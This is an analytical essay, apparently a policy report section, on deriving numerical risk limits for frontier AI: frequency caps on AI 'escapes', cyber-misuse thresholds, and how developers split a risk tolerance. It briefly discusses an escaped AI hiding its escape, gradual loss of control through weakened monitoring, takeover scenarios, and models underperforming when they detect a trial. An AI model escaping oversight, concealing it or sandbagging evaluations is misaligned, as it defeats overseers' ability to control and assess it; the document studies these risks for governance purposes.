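Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, offer a definition closer to core damage. They study AI agents that write code inside an AI company, and define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This state comes before the harm and could have many causes. A company could partly test for it with drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent. But the definition leaves out systems that customers run, and the link between this state and catastrophe is unknown.

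A frequency limit probably needs a narrower event than any of these. One possibility is an "escape", in which an AI system runs for more than a day on computers its developer cannot shut down. An escape has a clear beginning, and many scenarios of sudden takeover include something like it. A limit on escapes would not cover a gradual loss of control in which people hand over decisions voluntarily, or a disaster that a system causes using access its operators gave it. A capable system might also hide its escape, a problem that does not arise with reactor core damage.

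### How often the state may occur

Suppose for now that no risk bypasses the escape. The chain rule then gives the highest permitted frequency:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\text{pathway budget}}{P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{escape})}$$

With a budget of 3 in 100,000 a year and a conditional probability of 3%, the limit on escapes is once in 1,000 years. If the conditional probability is 30%, the limit is once in 10,000 years. These limits apply to the whole world and all developers combined. If a third of the loss-of-control risk budget is set aside for pathways that bypass an escape, 2 in 100,000 remain, and the first limit tightens to once in 1,500 years.

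A regulator who cannot choose between conditional probabilities of 3% and 30% should average the probabilities, not the limits they imply. If both values seem equally likely, the average is 16.5%, which allows one escape in about 5,500 years. The higher value has more influence on this limit because it contributes most of the expected risk. The NRC also uses averages, called mean estimates, to judge whether plants meet its health objectives, though it warns in its policy that an average does not remove the need to understand the uncertainty behind it.

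The regulator could also set limits at two points, as the NRC does with core damage and large early release. Suppose one escape in ten lasts more than a week, and 3% of those long escapes lead to catastrophe. The regulator could then allow one escape every 100 years and one long escape every 1,000 years, because 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.03 is again 3 in 100,000 a year. The first limit tests prevention, and the ratio between the two tests how well people can recover control. A developer with no recovery plan could not compensate by claiming that its systems would almost never escape.

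Detecting a serious breach of the limit would take less time than confirming compliance. If escapes happened at the limit of once in 1,000 years, the chance of seeing one in the first decade would be about 1%, so an early escape would be strong evidence that the true frequency was over the limit. Ten years without an escape would be only weak evidence of compliance, because even if escapes were ten times as frequent as the limit allowed, a decade would pass without one about 90% of the time.

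### Why a fixed limit expires

An escaped model from 2026 and one from 2030 would each count as one escape, but the 2030 model would probably be more dangerous. It might be better at copying itself, earning money, deceiving people or breaking into other computers. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into more important roles with wider access. An escaped system might then be able to reach more useful systems, and people who depended on it might hesitate to shut it down.

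The response may also come too late. Carlucci and colleagues describe a case in which the safety team orders a system to stop only after the harm has occurred, because a warning or an approval took too long. A faster system can do more damage during the same delay. Reactors do not suddenly become more powerful between inspections, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company can replace a model overnight while its monitoring remains tuned to the previous one.

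Suppose the conditional probability starts at 3% and doubles every year (an invented rate). If the limit stays at one escape in 1,000 years, the permitted risk rises from 3 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000 after two years. This one pathway would then exceed the regulator's entire tolerance of 10 in 100,000, even if every developer kept to the limit.

The regulator could allow for growth from the start. If the conditional probability begins at $p_0$ and multiplies by $g$ each year, a limit based on a higher value $p_{\text{limit}}$ lasts for

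$$t = \frac{\ln(p_{\text{limit}} / p_0)}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

A limit based on 30% would therefore last about 3.3 years at this rate. A limit based on 100% would never expire, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it would allow only one escape in 33,000 years. Using 100% treats every escape as a catastrophe and gives up the advantage of using an intermediate state.

The probability could also fall. Governments might get better at finding and shutting down escaped systems, partly by practising on minor incidents, and other AI systems could help them. Better alignment might make an escaped system less likely to do harm. These improvements are plausible, but a regulator should not loosen the limit until there is evidence that they work, because growth in capabilities is easier to observe than growth in society's ability to respond.

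Every limit should therefore have an expiry date, and a regulator could review it sooner after a large jump in capabilities or in the speed of AI research. Another option is to set separate limits for models of different ability, as the NRC allows for different classes of reactor, with all the classes sharing the pathway budget. For example, the limit could be one escape in 2,000 years for weaker models, at a conditional probability of 3%, and one in 20,000 years for stronger models, at 30%. Each class would then use half of the pathway budget of 3 in 100,000. The stronger class would still need a new limit whenever models became so capable that the 30% estimate was too low.

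### Is there a chain of events at all?

Carlucci and colleagues object to fault trees and event trees, the usual methods for modelling loss of control, on the grounds that they assume that particular parts fail and that something identifiable sets off the accident. A loss of control may instead come from interactions among people, software and company rules, with no single part failing.

Carlucci and colleagues illustrate this with a generic AI company whose safeguards they reconstructed from public documents. Over several months, managers grant more exceptions to the rules on what agents may do. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows, but the number of reviewers does not. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken control because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. A problem that one safeguard would once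 have caught may now get past all of them. The team could not confirm from the public documents that this happens at any real company.

Carlucci and colleagues also object to quantifying the risk of loss of control. They accept that analysts can model cyberattacks quantitatively, because there is a standard way to break attacks into steps and there are decades of data on attackers. For loss of control, they argue, there is no established way to define the steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a base rate, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. They decline to give likelihoods for their own scenarios because the figures would suggest false precision.

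A limit on an intermediate state does not depend on one particular chain of events. The chain rule holds whether the state arose from a broken part, a gradual decline or an interaction between healthy parts. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues use even begins by defining hazardous states, which lead to losses when they coincide with bad enough conditions. For example, a company's safeguards might not match the actual abilities of the model it is using, which is effectively an intermediate state.

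This reply is a convincing argument that a regulator can define a dangerous mismatch between model and safeguards without knowing how often it leads to catastrophe. But the regulator would need to know that to derive a limit on how often the mismatch may occur.

Interactions also make the conditional probability easy to underestimate. Suppose a company's controls are tight half the time and loose the other half. When they are tight, escapes happen at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, and 3% lead to catastrophe. When they are loose, the rate is 18 in 10,000, and 30% lead to catastrophe. Averaged over time, the conditional probability is 16.5%. But nine in ten escapes happen while the controls are loose, so the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe is about 27%. An analyst who tested the company's emergency response on ordinary days would underestimate that chance.

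Some protection does not depend on a numerical limit. Carlucci and colleagues derive a rule that if a model outgrows its safeguards, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. They also suggest measures an auditor could track, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Nuclear regulation also combines numbers with fixed requirements. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) based its framework for future reactors on the health objectives, but it also required every design to include five lines of defence, from physical security to emergency measures.

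## Turning a pathway's share into limits on capabilities and safeguards

A developer with a cyber risk budget of 2 in 100,000 a year can test a new model and its safeguards, but cannot directly observe whether the risk is within budget. Someone therefore has to work out which test results would keep it there. Researchers have made the most progress on this for cybercrime, which happens often enough to provide data.

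### A budget, a test score and a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose linking each budget to a KRI threshold and a KCI threshold. Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. If a model scores 60% (the KRI threshold), its developer has to protect it from theft at the third level of a published security scale (the KCI threshold). This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% (the budget).

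A risk model connects the three numbers, so any two determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can mainly vary how capable their models are. A developer that cannot reach the required KCI threshold must pause development until it can.

KCIs cover three kinds of safeguard. Containment stops people from stealing the model and stops the model from escaping on its own. Deployment measures limit what users can make the model do, and a developer could track how many conversations get past them each month. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model capable of harm will not cause it. One possible indicator is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can accurately reverse-engineer. In early 2025, no assurance process gave strong guarantees for a large language model, so a developer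 could have set a KCI threshold for assurance but could not have met it. This is a serious gap for any loss-of-control budget.

Some key risk indicators (KRIs) track changes outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models, because the threat can grow while a model's test score stays the same.

Most existing tests also provide little information about harm, so Campos and colleagues suggest designing a test around a chosen increase in risk. Experts would identify the cybersecurity tasks that a model would have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks would make up the test, so its scores could be interpreted in terms of risk from the start.

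### From a scenario to expected harm

The scheme depends on the risk model that links a pathway's share to limits on capabilities and safeguards. Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, offer a six-step method for building such a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, most of which they dropped as unrealistic, rare or repetitive. The nine that remained run from amateur fraud to espionage by states.

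2. **Split each scenario into factors.** Multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success gives the expected damage per year. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage of the attack.

3. **Estimate the factors without AI.** The team used incident data and asked a specialist to review each model. To find out whether such reviews catch errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three.

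4. **Choose the tests.** A suitable test is one that researchers trust, that bears on the scenario, and that the best models have not yet mastered. The team settled on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Each has 40 tasks.

5. **Connect the tests to the factors.** Experts imagine a model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate each factor in a world where the attackers have that model, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. Repeating this for about five levels of difficulty gives points on a curve, and the team fills in the rest.

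6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws values for all the factors from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across experts. The result is a spread of possible values for the expected yearly damage.

The fifth step can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and few people know both AI and the field in question. Nine cybersecurity experts therefore estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the team prompted language models to play the experts and had one human check the results for implausible values.

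In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage, and no single factor explained the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. As the test tasks got harder, the human experts disagreed more, and the simulated experts' estimates fell further below theirs. This makes it harder to set limits on future models, because those limits have to rest on the estimates for hard tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

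### Running the calculation backwards

The six steps lead from a test score to expected harm. Murray and colleagues outline how a regulator could work in the other direction, starting from a limit on expected harm. The regulator would estimate how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then translate the overall limit into a limit for that scenario. The model would show what level of safeguards keeps the scenario under its limit, and tests would show whether the real safeguards reach that level.

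An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $1 billion a year to the expected damage from cybercrime, and judges that one scenario, in which criminal groups extort money from small firms, accounts for a tenth of the risk. The scenario's budget is $100 million. Suppose the experts then give these estimates:

| Hardest test tasks the model can solve | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage | Added by AI |
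|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Easy | 55 | 20 | 11% | $1 million | $121 million | $21 million |
| Medium | 60 | 25 | 12% | $1 million | $180 million | $80 million |
| Hard | 80 | 25 | 20% | $1.25 million | $500 million | $400 million |

A model that can solve medium tasks fits within the budget without safeguards, but one that can solve hard tasks fits only if its safeguards remove at least three quarters of the added damage. The KRI threshold therefore lies between medium and hard tasks, and for models above it, the KCI threshold is a 75% reduction in the added damage.

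The effect of safeguards has to be accounted for separately because Murray and colleagues' curve leaves it out. They assume that attackers can make full use of the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and modify.

Turning a 75% reduction into a KCI threshold that a developer can test requires knowing how persistent attackers are, as well as how good the filter is. A filter that blocks 75% of harmful requests prevents less than 75% of the harm, because an attacker can try again. If each request has an independent 25% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries five times will succeed 76% of the time. To hold the chance of success over five attempts to 25%, the filter would have to block about 94% of requests.

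The scenario's assumed share of the risk matters just as much. If the extortion scenario accounts for a twentieth of the added risk instead of a tenth, its budget is $50 million, and the model that solves medium tasks no longer fits within it. The nine scenarios do not determine this share, so someone has to choose it before using the test scores to judge whether a model is within budget.

The example uses a budget in dollars because the method does not yet give the chance of a catastrophe. The spread of the method's results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they advise modelling such events separately. A pathway budget of 2 in 100,000 a year concerns only extreme events.

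Test scores also lose their meaning quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet later solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%. A real model had thus reached the threshold in Campos and colleagues' fictional example within a year of its publication. By July 2026 the leading score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected Cybench as a risk indicator because it no longer distinguished strong models. A regulator who had tied a budget to Cybench would have had to repeat the expert survey with a new test.

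### A network that includes the defenders

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no limits on ability, often with no clear baseline. A few companies have used numbers. The AI company Magic set one threshold at a tenfold cut in what certain attacks would cost an expert. In an early framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but it later removed the figure for unknown reasons.

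Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. An analyst can use it to combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one calculation, and to update the answer when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a regulator wants less than a 10% chance that AI adds more than $1 billion to yearly cyber damage. In a small invented network, that chance depends on whether a new model is strong at hacking (30% probability) and whether defences lag behind attackers (40% probability).

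| | Defences keep up | Defences lag |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 5% |
| Strong model | 10% | 50% |

Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives a 9.6% chance of exceeding the $1 billion mark, just inside the limit. The model then passes a test that strong models pass 90% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is strong rises from 30% to 79%, which raises the chance of exceeding $1 billion to 21%, above the limit. If software companies then fix flaws quickly enough to cut the chance of lagging defences to 5%, the risk falls to 9.8%, within the limit again, even though the model and its test score have not changed.

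Experts estimate the probabilities where data are scarce. An analyst can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of observations, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. For example, an estimate of 20% weighted as ten cases counts as two successes in ten attempts. If 20 real attempts then produce ten successes, the combined estimate is 12 in 30, or 40%.

The two approaches overlap, because Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their factors. The difference, according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, is that the SaferAI method follows individual attacks in detail, while the Berkeley proposal describes the wider system of attackers, defenders and controls. The Berkeley proposal aims to estimate a probability that could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

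A network is hard to fill in when an effect has many causes. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small and to answer narrow questions, and they do not propose a definitive threshold.

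The SaferAI method is the more direct way to derive a limit on a test score, since experts estimate how a given score would change each factor. The network is better suited to deciding whether a change in safeguards or defences allows a more capable AI model. A regulator would probably want both, and participants in the workshop expected the field to need more than one kind of risk model.

### What a limit of $1 billion a year would require

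Anterola and colleagues come closest to carrying out the whole derivation for a real model. They wanted a minimum standard that all the leading companies could share, and they tried to translate the companies' differently worded cyber thresholds into expected harm. For each type of cybercrime $j$, the expected harm per year is

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts, $P_j$ is the chance that one succeeds and $h_j$ is the average harm from a success. AI's contribution is the difference it makes, added up over all types:

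$$\Delta E[H_{\text{AI}}] = \sum_j \left( E[H_{j,\text{AI}}] - E[H_{j,\text{baseline}}] \right)$$

They start from a baseline of $500 billion a year in cyber damage worldwide without AI. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on global security spending. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central figure, but many victims never report a crime and the FBI's data do not cover the whole world.

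Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten types of crime. For email fraud against businesses, they assume two million attempts a year, a 17% success rate and a loss of $250,000 per successful attempt, for a total of $85 billion. They assume that AI adds 15% more attempts, or 300,000, and that 20% of these succeed, which adds $15 billion in losses. Across all ten types, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) adds $67.9 billion in harm a year.

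Safeguards enter as exposure, the amount of AI-enabled harm that remains possible compared with ordinary public access. To stay below $1 billion, exposure can be at most

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{\$67.9 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The developer would therefore have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm that public access would cause. This is a KCI threshold, and the estimates for different kinds of release show how demanding it is:

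| Who can use the model | Exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, as a download | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's service | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Almost 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

Only the last two meet the target. But Anterola and colleagues guessed the exposure figures, and if the ones for vetted customers were too low by a factor of just over three, that kind of release would miss the target too. They therefore treat 1.5% as a target for auditors and don't claim that any company achieves it. An auditor would have to measure how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users defeat the filters, and how easily thieves could take over accounts or steal the model.

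Most of the other inputs are guesses too. The values for the ten types of crime were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so the split between types is an assumption. Raising the baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion would lower the permitted exposure from about 7% to about 0.7%. The most robust result is that unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion, because this holds across this whole range.

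The calculation leaves out two effects, one that would lower the total and one that would raise it. The first is AI's help to defenders, which is probably greatest against mass crimes such as email fraud. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defenders cancelled out three quarters of the harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The second is AI's effect on existing attacks, because the calculation counts only additional attacks and leaves existing ones at their old success rates. If existing attacks by the three less skilled groups also succeeded at the new rates, the total would rise by $96.5 billion, based on the same table, and the permitted exposure would fall to about 0.6%.

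### What the dollar figure does not measure

The $1 billion comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophe, which concerns a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. The largest item is 1.92 million additional account thefts at $10,000 each. No number of these thefts would meet the law's definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough point of reference.

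In their table, only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion each on average, at $3 billion and $10 billion. Multiplying attempts by success rates gives about 0.0026 additional successful attacks of these types a year due to AI, or about one every 380 years. If any attack costing over $1 billion counted as a catastrophe, this rate would be about 130 times the illustrative cyber budget of 2 in 100,000.

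That result depends entirely on two assumed success rates, 0.2% and 0.1%. Anterola and colleagues kept them above zero for transparency and note that the rates hardly affect the total in dollars. But they would be the most important numbers in the table for a catastrophe budget. The table also implies about seven attacks a year costing $3 billion or more even without AI, and someone could check that figure against incident records.

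The calculation has another problem when used to derive a limit on capabilities. Its KRI is a test in which a model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, completed it in two of ten, and the added harm for a model at that level is $55.9 billion. For a model that never completes it, the added harm is still $49.9 billion.

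No score on this test would therefore bring the harm from public access below $1 billion. The permitted exposure rises only from 1.5% for Mythos Preview to 2% for a model that scores zero. Nearly three quarters of the harm comes from less skilled crime, and the calculation holds that part constant whatever the score. A weaker model would presumably help those criminals less, but the calculation includes no test to measure how much less.

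Even for the skilled attacks, the test is only loosely linked to the harm. Taking the success rate directly from the test gives 60%, while multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack, mostly borrowed from the SaferAI study, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% in their totals and leave the sevenfold difference unresolved.

### The thresholds that came out

Anterola and colleagues finally propose a cyber threshold that would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole simulated attack even once. They argue that going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding marks a real change in ability, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack. The threshold does not depend on the dollar calculation, so they argue it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They also propose higher thresholds for models that find software flaws by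 themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets.

The rule has to fix how much computing the model may use, because models complete more of the attack when they can work for longer. It allows 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the outcome. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. Bad luck can also affect the result, since a model that completes the attack 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time.

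A shared threshold of this kind is still useful. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as high-risk for cyberattacks under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger results did not require any action under it. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act. But it is an ordinary capability threshold. It requires better safeguards without specifying how good they must be, so a developer who follows it cannot tell whether the risk is within a budget.

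Anterola and colleagues do not reach a threshold for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no useful count of attempts, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. They therefore assign no values to attempts or deaths. They also found no test validated by outside researchers that covers a whole attack and that the best models have not yet mastered.

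The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's trials, in which experts work on a plan with or without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. A model may also perform below its real ability if it detects that it is in a trial.

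Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold for biology. It would apply when a model raised the estimated chance of a successful attack by a set factor, such as 2, even after allowing for uncertainty in the experts' estimates. The increase would have to come from the stages that need materials or practical skill. They reason that better information alone would leave the overall chance unchanged.

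Their own formula, which multiplies the chances at each stage, supports this only for stages that are already close to 100%. Otherwise, raising an easy stage from 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance, just as raising a hard one from 1% to 2% does. The hard stages deserve more attention because their chances can rise further, by a factor of up to 100 for a stage at 1%, compared with 2.5 for a stage at 40%.

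Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, gets a limit on speed instead of a harm budget because it could worsen many other risks and doesn't belong to a single pathway. A company would cross the limit if AI sped up its progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than the company's best model 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4.

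The limit is based on past progress. A new model's score reflects progress the company made before it could use that model in its research, so progress may already be faster by the time anyone calculates the rate.

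## Dividing the tolerance among developers, models and years

The budgets described so far treat AI as a single source of risk. But several companies build frontier models, each keeps several in service, and the risk recurs every year. If ten developers each keep their chance of causing a catastrophe within 1 in 10,000 a year, the total can be as high as 1 in 1,000 a year under the sum rule. A society that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for 50 years accepts about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe over the whole period.

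### Shares for developers

If the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 covers all ten developers, equal shares give each of them 1 in 100,000. As with pathways, equal shares depend on how the regulator counts developers. A company could nearly double its share by splitting in two, and an eleventh developer would shrink everyone else's. Sharing by computing power would remove the reward for splitting, but it would give the largest allowance to the developer with the most data centres.

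Some developers will also be beyond the regulator's reach, and their risk counts towards the total too. If $T$ is the tolerance, $R$ is the risk from outsiders and $m$ is the number of developers the regulator controls, each can have

$$\frac{T - R}{m}.$$

If the tolerance is 10 in 100,000 and outsiders account for 6, four regulated developers get 1 each. If outsiders account for 10, nothing is left for the regulated developers, and even shutting them down would not bring the total below the tolerance.

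The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, avoids this problem by starting from what is achievable. It suggests setting the risk target at the level the United States could reach alone if other countries did not regulate adequately, then adjusting it as they act. In its example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period. Outside assessors with employee-level access to the companies would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it. This might lower the chance of takeover to about 40%, which the group converts into an average of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies.

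The group itself calls this limit enormously high. The limit is a target for reducing risk under competition and does not indicate whether the public would accept a 40% chance of takeover. But a regulator that cannot achieve its preferred tolerance still needs a number to enforce, and could derive one this way.

### Shares for models

Each developer then has to divide its share among its models. A company might have a share of 1 in 100,000 a year, release four models a year and keep each in service for three years. It would then have twelve models in service at once, and an equal split would give each one less than 1 in a million a year.

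A company can retire a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, which goes on using part of the share for as long as anyone runs it. The risk from an old model can also grow if, as Caputo and colleagues point out, someone finds a new way around its safeguards or builds software that makes it more capable. They suggest grouping similar older models and retesting a representative of each group. A developer that uses its whole share at release will exceed it if the risk later grows.

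Some risk comes from using several models together. An attacker might plan an operation with one company's model and write the code with another's, splitting the task so that neither model receives an obviously harmful request. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows for tests in which evaluators divide a task among several models. If every company tests only its own model, no company's share of the tolerance will include the combined risk.

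### Adding up the years

To add up risk over time, analysts use the hazard rate $\lambda(t)$, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard $H$ over a period of length $T$, and the probability $P$ of catastrophe within it, are

$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

A constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year for 50 years gives $H = 0.005$ and $P = 0.499\%$. If ten developers each run that risk, their hazards add, so $H = 0.05$ and $P = 4.9\%$. While $H$ is small, $P$ is almost equal to it, so adding the annual figures gives roughly the right probability. At higher hazards the sum is too high. For example, 10% a year for ten years adds up to 100%, but the probability is 63%.

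The same formula can be used to check the AI Futures Project's figure. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread over three companies and 18 months, this comes to 0.95% per company per month, which rounds to the group's 1%. But 18 months is how long the transition takes at full speed, and a limit on risk would presumably slow it down. If it took 30 months, the average would have to fall to 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. If the three companies each stayed at 1% for 30 months, their combined risk would be 59%.

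A yearly limit therefore needs either a set number of years or a separate limit on the total risk. To keep the risk over 50 years below 0.1%, for example, the average has to stay below about 2 in 100,000 a year. The limit can vary over time. The AI Futures Project expects the early months of its transition to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average. A developer could also ask for a large allowance now in exchange for a small one in ten years, but neither the developer nor the regulator can guarantee that the risk will by then be low enough to stay within the smaller allowance.

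### Counting only what a developer adds

Many developers are reluctant to accept a fixed share of a total they don't control. An alternative is marginal-risk accounting, in which a developer counts only the risk its model adds to the existing risk from other developers' models. As discussed earlier, a moving baseline lets small increases accumulate from one model to the next. Marginal accounting can also fail within a single round of releases.

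Three companies are about to release models, any one of which could help a terrorist group make a pathogen. This risk is zero without the models and 30 in 100,000 a year with one or more of them, since the group needs only one. The tolerance is 10 in 100,000 a year. Each company assumes that the other two will go ahead, compares the risk with and without its own model, and finds no difference. All three pass with a marginal risk of zero, even though the total risk is three times the tolerance.

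One fix is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each company's contribution over every order in which the three could have released. A company adds 30 in the third of orders where it comes first and nothing in the rest, so its average is 10. The three averages add up to the true total of 30, as Shapley values always do. Each company's limit is 3.3, a third of the tolerance, so all three now exceed it.

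However, the repaired figure no longer describes how much one company can change the risk. If a single company withdraws, the risk is still 30, and the public loses whatever good its model would have done. The main argument for marginal accounting is that a company acting alone needs to know how much the risk would fall if it held back, and the risk may not fall at all.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that a careful developer could make things worse by pausing while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but every company can make it about its competitors. It also depends on a company's forecast of what its competitors will do, and the company profits if that forecast is pessimistic.

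The argument is much weaker for a regulator who can bind all three companies, because the regulator can compare a world with all three models to a world with none and count the full 30. Marginal accounting is a bad way to decide whether an industry is within its tolerance, though it can reasonably help one company understand its choices.

### What the companies' frameworks say

The frameworks of the leading companies use two different comparisons, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

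Developers mostly define dangerous capabilities by comparing a model with a world that has no frontier AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond the tools available in 2021. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Google DeepMind's baseline for similar weapons as a world without generative AI. Meta's test is whether the outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI. With any of these baselines, all three companies in the example would cross the threshold, however many competitors they had.

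Other developers matter when a company decides what to do about a dangerous model. Google DeepMind writes in its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that the framework would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This describes a limit of the framework and does not by itself loosen any requirement.

OpenAI's framework has a marginal-risk provision that allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real restrictions, but if several companies adopted the same rule, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, which would then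 determine the level of protection for the whole industry. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has changed its position most openly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. If it believes that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to publish four things:

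- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to state the absolute risk of its models and to say when that risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is small. Anthropic also limits the argument from competition. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

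*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay about the change from inside Anthropic, notes that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On that reading, the new version makes an old exception visible. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about such constraints over commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

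Publishing the absolute figure is the most useful of these requirements for dividing a tolerance, because absolute risks from several companies can be added up after allowing for overlap. As the example with three zeros shows, this doesn't work for marginal risks when each company calculates its own by taking the other companies' risks as given.

### How a risk ceiling limits the pace of development

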